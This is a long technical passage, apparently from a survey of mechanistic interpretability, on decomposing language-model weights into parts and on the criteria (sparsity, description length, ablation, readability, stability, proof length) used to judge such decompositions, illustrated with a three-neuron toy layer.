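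The test can be too strict. A model with many features in superposition has many inactive mechanisms that each add a little noise. If 50 of them each add 0.1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.1, the total is zero. An unrestricted search could remove the 50 negative ones and shift the output by 5, even though no single mechanism matters. So the evaluation uses the same values of r_c for all the texts in a batch, which makes it hard to exploit noise on any one text. The researchers acknowledge that how strongly a faithful decomposition should resist such a search is still an open question.

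### Results on a model with 67 million weights

The largest full decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is of a four-layer transformer with the same width as GPT-2 small, trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The researchers did not decompose the embedding and unembedding matrices, and gave the other matrices 38,912 subcomponents in total. After training, 9,972 subcomponents were in use, and each position needed an average of 205 of them, or about 2 per cent.

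The original model has a loss of 2.71. The table shows the loss with different masks and how far through its training run, as a share of the whole, the original model was when it reached that loss. All the decomposition rows leave out the remainder.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones, plus the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
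| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pieces add up almost exactly to the original model. Keeping only the pieces marked as needed raises the loss by about 0.2, back to its level after an eighth of the model's training, so the pieces marked as unneeded must together do something useful. The few comparable figures for other methods are no better. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features raised the loss to its level after 10 per cent of training.

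The researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use, by a slightly different definition (active at least once per million tokens), stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 over this eightfold range, while transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. This is strong evidence that spare capacity doesn't create new units in this method, in contrast to the feature splitting seen in dictionaries. The analyst still has some influence because the penalties need tuning, and the researchers report that too weak a frequency penalty gives fewer pieces with more functions each.

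Another test for splitting compared output directions between small and large versions. Of the features in a transcoder with 4,000 features, 57 per cent had more than one close match in a transcoder with 32,000. The figure for weight pieces was only 2.7 per cent. This comparison is less convincing because weight pieces from different runs tend not to resemble each other much, which would lower the figure even if pieces did split.

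When used to replace all four MLP layers, the weight pieces raised the loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity, whether the researchers counted active units per matrix, active units per layer or active parameters. These transcoders had been trained in the usual way, to imitate each layer's output, while the weight pieces had been trained on the model's final output. When the researchers retrained the transcoders on the final output too, the weight pieces no longer had an advantage.

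The retrained transcoders did much worse on activations unlike those they were trained on. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and the best of these raised the loss by only 0.18. When given activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements, they raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with those errors raised the loss by 0.32 at best when the errors were present, and by 1.6 to 2.2 when they were absent. The weight pieces raised it by about 0.32 to 0.42 in every arrangement. The transcoders seem to have partly learned to correct each other's mistakes, which lowers the loss but isn't something the original MLP layers do.

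In an automated test, the pieces were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. It is less clear how the pieces interact, because GELU mixes the effects of different pieces of W_in, as it does with singular vectors. The researchers can estimate how strongly one piece influences another on a given text, but they can't yet replace the model with a readable computation built from the pieces.

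### Attention spread over several heads

The model has six heads per layer, and the method decomposes their stacked query matrices as one matrix. A query piece therefore has a single reading direction v_a for all the heads, and a writing direction that divides into one block u_a^h for each head h. Key pieces have the same form. For two positions separated by an offset t, the attention score becomes

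s_ij^h = Σ_a Σ_b (v_a · x_i) (u_a^h · R_t u_b^h) (v_b · x_j),

where R_t is the rotation from the position encoding and the small remainders are left out. The middle factor is a fixed number for each pair of pieces, head and offset. Any change of a head's query and key coordinates that leaves the model unchanged also leaves this number unchanged.

The second layer used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs, far fewer than the millions of feature pairs that a dictionary of activations produces.

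One of these pairs accounts for attention to the previous token. Both of its pieces are needed at over 96 per cent of positions, and their interaction is strongest at short offsets. The pair acts in several heads, but an analyst working head by head would have found only one "previous-token head", which gives the previous token about 60 per cent of its attention. When the researchers removed the pair's query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

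The removal is stronger evidence here than the weights are. The method doesn't confine a piece to one head, so, as the researchers point out, finding that most pieces have some weight in every head is only weak evidence that they work in every head. The researchers also checked what the heads move when they attend to recent tokens. The heads seemed to read from largely different subspaces, which would let the layer carry more information than one head could, but the results differed only slightly from those for random matrices.

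The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. In a third, more specialised behaviour, one query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with one key piece for "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". The query piece also responds to the verb in "she is", but its importance is usually low in that case because no matching key precedes the verb. The detector is rather crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

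### Stronger attacks and hidden duplicates

The needed pieces should be sufficient whatever happens to the others, and the decomposition meets this condition only against weak attacks. The researchers let the search for harmful masks run for longer and longer on a batch of 128 texts:

| Steps of search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
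| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, turning down supposedly unneeded pieces makes the model far worse than one that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability, which would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The researchers say they don't want complete resistance, because of the noise problem described above. But the search had to use the same values of r_c for all 128 texts, so noise on individual texts is unlikely to explain all of the damage. The researchers expect better search methods to produce much more resistant decompositions.

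Duplicated mechanisms cause a problem that even a perfect search for harmful masks would not detect. If two mechanisms do the same job and either is enough, the importance penalty favours marking one as needed and the other as unneeded. The second can then be on, off or halfway without changing the output, because the first is always on. The decomposition passes the test but accounts for only one of the two mechanisms, and removing that one to erase some knowledge would leave the knowledge in the model.

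Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for missing duplicates by removing each piece twice, once from the full model and once from the needed pieces alone. If removing a piece does damage only in the second case, a duplicate of it is probably among the discarded pieces or in the remainder. They trained a small model to copy a number through either of two attention layers, and the decomposition missed many of the attention pieces. They also found preliminary signs of missing duplicates in a language model. The test works for only a small fraction of pieces, so nobody yet knows how common the problem is.

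### Decomposing a model for a few inputs

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to find only the pieces that a few inputs need. Christensen and Smith applied the stochastic version to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP layer were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of one athlete's subcomponents in the original model made it much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on the other sentence. The model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the edit affected only its ability to get from the athlete to the sport.

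They also decomposed a two-layer toy model trained to perform induction, where the right answer is known. The method found one piece each for the queries and keys of both layers and for the values of the first, as expected from the standard account of induction heads. The second layer's values needed 11 pieces, presumably because the head has to distinguish 128 tokens.

Two sentences leave much about the pieces undetermined, though. Suppose every target input has the form (x, 0). Two pieces with the same writing direction, one with reading direction (1, 0) and the other with (1, 5), give identical results on all of these inputs. On (0, 1), however, the first outputs nothing and the second outputs 5 times its writing direction. Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this by training on ordinary text alongside the target inputs. On target inputs, the search for harmful masks can remove the remainder,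 so the pieces must perform the whole computation without it. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on and computes whatever the pieces don't, while the penalties discourage the pieces from interfering.

One test of this approach used a 12-layer model and the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Of the 248 parts of the weights it found, some mattered for only one prompt. Removing these parts erased that prompt's completion and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged. Parts learned without ordinary text reconstructed the two prompts correctly, but removing any of them severely disrupted the model's behaviour on other text.

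The researchers then swapped the writing directions within each of two pairs of pieces, one pair in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer, and adjusted their sizes. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. This is better evidence than another removal, because training never optimised for swaps. The researchers tried only these two pairs, so the result wasn't picked from many attempts, but memorised three-word sequences are an easy case.

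An edit based on the full decomposition did less well. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes changing one piece so that the four-layer model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects. The paper describes the example as cherry-picked.

### Agreement between runs

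The researchers also ran the full decomposition with five random seeds and matched each piece to its most similar counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. It was lower for whole rank-one pieces, at 0.28, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions.

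Transcoders trained on the model's final output were slightly less consistent between seeds than the weight pieces, scoring 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the type. But transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81, well above the weight pieces, so consistency is not yet an argument for dividing the weights. The researchers respond that faithfulness matters more than agreement between seeds, and that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

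Vigouroux and Sharkey report stronger agreement for their targeted method. They decomposed the four-layer model twice for the numpy and pandas prompts, and the reading directions in particular were very similar. They also decomposed it for each prompt separately. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions: 18 only in numpy's, 19 only in pandas's and 32 in both.

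The least consistent directions were those that query and key pieces write. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that queries and keys drift together during training, so that they still match each other but no longer use quite the same vectors as the original model. Training with adversarial masks should prevent this, since a learned key piece also has to work with the original queries, but apparently doesn't do so completely. Higher-rank mechanisms also cause disagreement, since each run can divide them into rank-one pieces differently.

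The 69 matches need qualifying, because the same two prompts activate 1,708 pieces in the full decomposition of the model, rather than 77. When two mechanisms in one matrix always act together in fixed proportions on the target inputs, the targeted method can merge them into one piece without losing accuracy. More varied inputs would separate them. The choice of target inputs therefore partly determines how finely the method divides the model, much as dictionary size does for a sparse autoencoder.

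## By what criteria researchers choose

Neurons, singular vectors, dictionary features and learned weight pieces each do well on some measurements and badly on others, so the choice among them depends on which measurements should count. The criteria are easier to compare on a layer small enough to check by hand.

The layer reads two numbers and has three ReLU neurons. The rows of its matrix W are unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

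W = [[1, 0], [−0.5, 0.87], [−0.5, −0.87]].

The only inputs are these same three vectors, which we can call red, green and blue. Any two of them have a dot product of −0.5, so the red input gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), so red activates only its own neuron, and the same is true of green and blue.

Dividing W by rows gives three rank-one parts, one per neuron. SVD gives two. Both singular values are √1.5, about 1.22, so any pair of perpendicular axes is a valid choice. The choice that suits SVD best puts one axis along an input, here red:

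W = (1, −0.5, −0.5)^T (1, 0) + (0, 0.87, −0.87)^T (0, 1).

On the green input, the red-axis part outputs (−0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the other part outputs (0, 0.75, −0.75). They add up to (−0.5, 1, −0.5), which is correct.

### Exactness and invariance

A decomposition of the weights is exact if its parts add up to the original weights. Researchers who multiply out paths or use singular vectors rely on this criterion most, because it excludes learned replacements. Both divisions of W are exact, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A meaningless division can also be exact, since W = R + (W − R) for any matrix R. Parameter decomposition makes its sum exact in the same way, by including a remainder.

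For an approximate replacement, researchers measure how much worse the model gets. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give a common formula:

share of loss recovered = (L_removed − L_replaced) / (L_removed − L_original).

Here L_removed is the loss without the original component or a useful substitute. The result depends heavily on how one removes the component. Suppose the original loss is 2.7 and the replacement raises it to 2.9. If setting the component's output to zero raises the loss to 7.7, the replacement recovers 96 per cent of that increase. If using the component's average output raises the loss only to 3.7, the same replacement recovers 80 per cent.

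A decomposition is invariant if rewriting the weights without changing the model's function leaves its parts the same, except that they may be expressed in new coordinates. Researchers can test this by rewriting the weights in such a way and repeating the analysis. Invariance is the main argument for using the merged QK and OV matrices, and it counts against interpreting single query coordinates.

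In the three-neuron layer, we can double the red neuron's row and halve the weights later applied to its output without changing what the model computes. The row division still has the same three parts, with one doubled. But the singular values become 2.12 and 1.22, and the first SVD axis must now lie along red. If we double the green row instead, the first axis lies along green. The SVD axes therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

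Leaving W undivided passes both tests perfectly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* similarly argues that, without a simplicity requirement, one could call the entire network a single component and consider the decomposition complete.

### Sparsity and description length

Sparsity is the average number of parts needed per input. People who train dictionaries or decompose weights rely on it, usually together with a measure of error. The table counts the parts needed to reproduce the three-neuron layer's output exactly when the other parts contribute nothing.

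| Division | Red | Green | Blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows, with ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVD, with ReLU | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Rows, without ReLU | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SVD, without ReLU | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |

An input needs only one SVD part if it lies on one of the axes. The axes are 90 degrees apart and the inputs are 120 degrees apart, so at most one input can lie on an axis. If none does, SVD uses an average of 2 parts per input.

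With ReLU, the row division is sparser because each input needs only the part for its own neuron. Without ReLU, the red part outputs (1, 0, 0) for the red input, but the correct output is (1, −0.5, −0.5), so all three parts are necessary. The matrix W is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on W could select the sparser division each time.

A dictionary can be made trivially sparse by giving every input its own entry, so that each input uses only one. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, notes that many researchers still default to optimising the trade-off between sparsity and error despite its known limitations.

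Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length instead. Imagine sending the model's activations to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each active feature, you must say which one it is and how strong it is. With L0 active features out of D, and B bits for each strength, the message takes at most about

L0 (B + log_2 D) bits.

A larger dictionary may need fewer active features, but each one takes more bits to identify. With B = 7, the row division of W needs 8.6 bits per input and the SVD division needs 13.3. Without ReLU, the row division needs 25.8 bits, while the SVD division still needs 13.3.

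Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active per token. It needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 activations directly at 7 bits each. They also calculate that a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would need 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied by 7 instead of adding it. Naming one entry takes 128 × log_2 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, and its strength takes 7 more, for a total of 2,006. With that correction, the SAE still needs the fewest bits, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also slightly favours the SAE, as they acknowledge, because it explains only 93 per cent of the variance while the alternatives lose nothing.

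The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that this number is fixed, so it matters less as the data grow. That is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 features, but not for one with an entry for every possible text, which would always be larger than the data.

One test of description length as a criterion compared SAEs of different sizes that were trained on images of handwritten digits and had the same reconstruction error. Small SAEs with many active features learned fragments of strokes. Very large ones, which sparsity alone would have favoured, learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An SAE of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

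Description length also gives a rule for the "blue square" problem, where a dictionary can use one feature for a combination in place of two separate ones. Suppose two features each occur on 10 per cent of inputs, independently. If the dictionary keeps them separate, an average of 0.20 features are active per input, and the most efficient code for whether each feature is present takes 0.938 bits per input. Adding a third feature for the combination lowers the average to 0.19 active features but raises the description length to 0.954 bits. If the two features nearly always occur together, so that both are present on 9 per cent of inputs, adding the combined feature is worthwhile because it reduces the description length to 0.598 bits. A sparsity criterion would favour adding the combined feature in both cases, because it always lowers the average number of active features.

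However, which decomposition has the shorter description can depend on details of the encoding. A dictionary of 1,000 features with 85 active takes 1,442 bits at 7 bits per strength, slightly more than the GPT-2 SAE. At 3 bits per strength, the dictionary takes 1,102 bits and the SAE takes 1,145, so the order reverses. How precisely we need to know a feature's strength depends on the model and can't be derived from the formula.

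A short description can also be unreadable, like a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity, which requires the explanation of several features together to equal the sum of their separate explanations. Row parts meet this condition even after ReLU, because each writes to a different neuron. SVD parts don't meet it, since applying ReLU to the two SVD outputs separately on the green input and adding the results gives (0, 1, 0.25), while the layer's output is (0, 1, 0).

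The 2026 parameter decomposition also uses description length to group rank-one pieces into larger components. The researchers rarely used these groups because they could usually interpret the pieces individually.

### What happens when parts are removed

Ablation tests remove some parts of a model and measure the effect on the output. Parts are necessary if removing them destroys a behaviour, and sufficient if they preserve it when everything else is removed. Work on circuits and parameter decomposition depends on these tests. Barez and colleagues say that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

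In the three-neuron layer, the row division passes the strict test from parameter decomposition. On the red input, the other two parts only push their own neurons below zero, so ReLU gives the same result whether those parts are on, off or halfway. The SVD division needs both of its parts on the green input, because removing the second leaves (0, 0.25, 0.25), a tie between green and blue.

Many studies replace a part's output with another value instead of scaling down its weights. Mean ablation uses the part's average output. The three inputs sum to zero, so every part's average output is zero and the row division passes again. Resample ablation uses the part's output on a different input, and the row division can then fail. If we keep the red part's output on the red input but take the other two parts' outputs from the green input, the sum is (1, 1, −0.5), and the layer's output indicates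 both red and green. The green part's original output, which we replaced, carried the information that green was absent. So whether the row division gives a sufficient part for each input depends on whether the function we want to explain includes keeping the other neurons off.

Real circuits have the same problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation test:

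- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole units, the connections between them, or complete paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made all the same choices. The form in which an analyst writes the transformer also matters, because forms that are equivalent without intervention allow different ablations. With an ordinary residual network, a researcher can ablate a head's whole output, but ablating only what one head sends to another requires a form with a separate connection for each pair.

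Miller and colleagues retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which handles indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The circuit's score is the share of the full model's preference that remains when only the circuit is intact. The original study replaced the outputs of whole heads with their averages and reported a score of 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues found much higher scores when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. When they also specified the token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Scores were lower when they used outputs from other prompts instead of averages.

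The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. The original study averaged the preferences over prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's, but one can also calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 85 per cent, while averaging the percentages gives 288 per cent. In the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

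Researchers can disagree about which connections belong to a circuit even when they know the algorithm the model runs, because the answer depends on the kind of ablation they use. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Replacing that connection's signal with one from another text changes nothing, which puts the connection outside the circuit, but setting the signal to zero destroys the information, which puts it inside. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover the true circuits in such models, but they had used one kind of ablation to define the true circuits and another to search for them. When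 Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

I would not conclude from this that ablation scores are worthless.

Ablation results are clear when researchers state which information the ablation removes and why that information is part of the task. For example, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for a circuit that determines whether the model outputs a name as well as which name, and mean ablation for one that determines only which name.

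### Readability to people and model judges

A part is readable if a person can state its role and use that knowledge. Barez and colleagues measure this by asking people to predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation and comparing their accuracy. Such studies are slow and expensive, so most researchers use a language model instead. The language model usually describes a feature and then predicts its activity on new texts, as GPT-4o did in the tests of Lorsa. Advocates of dictionaries rely on the resulting scores more than other researchers do.

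Intruder detection tests interpretability without using the description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a judge sees four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't but activates some other feature, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the test to a model of protein structure and counts a feature as interpretable if the judge is right at least half the time.

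Both divisions of W could get a perfect score on this test. If we count a part as active when its input lies on the positive side of its reading direction, each row part is active on one colour. The red-axis SVD part is active only on red, and the other SVD part only on green. A judge would easily spot a green example among four red ones, or the reverse. Blue activates neither SVD part, so it would never appear in the test, even as an intruder. The SVD division would therefore get a perfect score without any part for blue, which it handles through negative values. Something similar may happen in real decompositions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the reading direction or against it.

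The scores have other weaknesses. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies structural shortcuts in the evaluation data, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. Scores vary much less when the pipeline is fixed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, and the automated readability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. So scores from one pipeline may be comparable even when scores from different papers are not.

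### Stability and computing cost

Researchers measure stability by matching the parts found in different runs, as in the seed experiments on dictionaries and weight pieces. Advocates of consistent dictionaries rely on this criterion most.

Changing W slightly is a better test than running the same SVD program on it twice, since the second run would give the same axes and we would learn nothing. Errors of 0.001 in W's entries would change the row parts by about that much, but they could turn the singular axes to any angle. A rule that the first axis must always lie along the first coordinate would make SVD perfectly stable, but no more meaningful. Standard forms for attention weights have the same limitation.

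Stable features aren't necessarily more interpretable. In the protein model, the most and least stable features showed no difference in interpretability when both groups were active equally often. Stability and interpretability were correlated in a broader sample, but partly because it included features for individual amino acids, which were both stable and interpretable by construction.

The resources a method needs are easier to measure, in arithmetic operations, memory or training data. Neurons rank first on this criterion because finding them takes no computation, and SVD ranks second. For a matrix the size of GPT-2 small's W_in, SVD takes a few billion multiplications. Training one of the 32,768-feature dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared took 8 billion tokens, and just computing the feature activations for that much text takes about 2 × 10^17 multiplications. For W, both divisions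 take almost no computation. This criterion can rule out a method that needs too much computation to run, but needing little computation is not evidence that a method finds the right parts.

### Usefulness for prediction and editing

A correct explanation should help someone predict or change what the model does. Researchers with practical aims care most about this criterion, and it has the advantage of letting them compare other methods on the same task.

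Suppose we want to remove the three-neuron layer's response to red. Deleting the red row part does this and leaves the responses to green and blue unchanged. Deleting the red-axis SVD part also does this, but reduces the responses to green and blue from 1 to 0.75. The row division does less well when the criterion is prediction on new inputs. One row part is enough for each of the original three inputs, but the input opposite red, (−1, 0), activates the green and blue neurons at 0.5 each, so it needs two row parts but only one SVD part.

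An SAE's readability is a poor guide to its usefulness for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs on both measures and found a rank correlation of about 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The researchers then developed a way to select features that improved steering by an average of 52.5 per cent over the strongest existing method. Among the selected features, the correlation between readability and steering performance fell towards zero, and it could turn negative for the most useful ones.

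But benchmarks of usefulness can be unreliable. Chanin audited six of the measures in *SAEBench*, checking whether their scores were repeatable, whether they could distinguish between SAEs during training, and, where possible, whether they agreed with the truth on artificial data with known features. Two measures did badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features linked to one class, such as a profession, and checks that detectors for the other classes still work. Spurious correlation removal tries to remove a bias, such as an association between profession and gender, from a classifier. In the versions that removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better.

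The artificial data also let Chanin test a perfect dictionary. Spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs when ten features were removed, which is the standard setting. When 500 were removed, the measure's correlation with true dictionary quality was −0.64.

The best measure was how well simple classifiers trained on a few SAE features performed on 113 datasets. Even this measure did not reliably separate variants of the same type of SAE. When the SAEs were very different, the informative measures ranked them in broadly similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.44. For similar SAEs the average correlation was 0.08, so a researcher comparing small variations could make almost any of them rank first by choosing the measure. Chanin tested how well the measures separate SAEs using only one language model, Gemma-2-2B, and the artificial data may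 differ from real activations in important ways.

A simpler check is to compare a trained dictionary with a random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze core components of SAEs at their random starting values and trained the rest. On classification with a single feature, the frozen versions were only 0.001 to 0.07 less accurate than fully trained ones. An SAE with random writing directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of editing specific facts. The paper concludes that editing performance alone can't distinguish learned features from random directions that happen to cover the space well. A successful edit is therefore better evidence when a random dictionary of the same size fails at it.

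### Proof length

An explanation can also help researchers prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures an explanation by the length of the proof it allows, counted in arithmetic operations, and by how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the model's true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

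The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its QK table, multiplied out to the level of tokens, is almost rank one, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second of about 13.

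An explanation of the model lets a proof treat many inputs together instead of checking all 16.8 million by running the model. The proof can then assume the most harmful possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out. This worst-case assumption resembles the adversarial masks of parameter decomposition, except that a proof must cover every case and not just those a search finds.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
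|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 0.999 |
| Divide the model into paths | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Also use how the head works | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Also approximate the QK table at low rank | 2^22 | 0.675 |
| The same, relying on SVD alone | 2^22 | 0.284 |

Path expansion does very well by this criterion. It makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The low-rank approximation does less well, since it weakens the guarantee without shortening the proof at this size. However, models whose QK tables were closer to rank one tended to get tighter guarantees from proofs that relied on this property. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that more faithful explanations give better proofs.

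A proof's length and the tightness of its bound are meaningful only together. A proof that accuracy is at least zero is very short, and running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the model. The criterion also depends on the property being proved, so parts that help bound accuracy may be useless for explaining a particular error.

In the three-neuron layer, proving that green activates only its own neuron is easier with rows, because each neuron depends on one part. With SVD, the blue neuron receives 0.25 from one part and −0.75 from the other, so we have to consider both parts together to prove that it stays off.

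The same difficulty grows quickly when a proof handles several matrices separately. The QK table is a product of four matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried approximating each of them at rank one. The actual error in the product was small, but assuming the worst combination of the four errors gave a bound orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying the matrices out first avoids this but makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to build up across layers. If so, even a correct account of a large model's main mechanisms might not lead to a short proof, because the proof would also have to deal with all the noise that the account leaves out.

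## Whether there is one right decomposition

Several decompositions of a network can do equally well on the same criterion. Realists attribute this to weak tests and expect better tests to reveal the mechanisms that a trained network really has. Pluralists think the right decomposition depends on what someone wants to explain.

### The realist and pluralist positions

Realism builds on assumptions that most people in the field share. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists them: activations encode the variables of an internal computation, layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and the circuits carry out algorithms that people can understand. Realists add that some descriptions of those algorithms are right and others wrong, even when they predict the same outputs on the texts studied. They expect only a right description to keep predicting outputs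 on new kinds of text, or to help an engineer choose which weights to edit.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parts of the weights that meet all their conditions are strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. In toy models, parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms that don't line up with single neurons, heads or layers. But Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks at all. This matters because the toy models were built to have known mechanisms, and nobody has done that for an ordinary language model.

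The case for more than one right decomposition is strongest when two questions need different information. Rosario Freytes holds that no factorisation is privileged apart from the scientific question being asked, and that a description is adequate if it keeps whatever determines the quantity to be explained. For example, the merged QK matrix is enough to explain attention scores, but not the gradients of W_Q and W_K. The choice is still not arbitrary, because the question and the standard of comparison together determine mathematically which descriptions are equivalent.

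Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a similar lesson from neuroscience. Researchers could still decode task variables from prefrontal cortex activity after leaving out the individually selective neurons, so studying single neurons would have missed part of the organisation. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, then looking for what stays the same across conditions. A realist could accept that advice, since a stable algorithm may exist even when the components that carry it out vary.

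Much of the evidence is about equal behaviour, meaning the same outputs, while the dispute is about equal computation, meaning the same intermediate steps.

### Exhaustive searches in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the field's criteria, a property called identifiability. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

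They searched in two directions. In the first, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own, kept those that made no errors, and looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested these matches with interchange interventions, which replace a value computed on one input with the same value computed on another, in both the algorithm and the network. If the match is perfect, the algorithm and the network give the same output after every replacement.

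| Question | Result for the XOR network | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|
| Is there only one circuit? | 85 perfect circuits | Behaviour |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | 535.8 on average | Internal values |
| Does only one algorithm fit? | Both of the two tested fit | Effects of changing internal values |
| Does an algorithm have only one location? | 159 mappings for the two algorithms together | Effects of changing internal values |

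The same neuron can have two interpretations that both fit its activations. For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of two binary inputs, it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for algorithm mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Selecting for sparsity didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

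These counts probably overstate the number of serious alternatives. Two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count separately. The labels must also be binary, although "the sum of the inputs" would describe the neuron above better than either OR or AND. XOR has only four input combinations, so the outputs rule out very few explanations. A realist would have more trouble dismissing the finding that two different algorithms both pass the intervention test.

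Researchers could use the same networks to check whether stricter tests help. They could count how many explanations meet parameter decomposition's requirement that no combination of changes to the unneeded parts disrupts the output. If thousands still do, realists need another criterion. If the remaining explanations differ only by known symmetries, most of the others had passed only because the earlier tests were weak.

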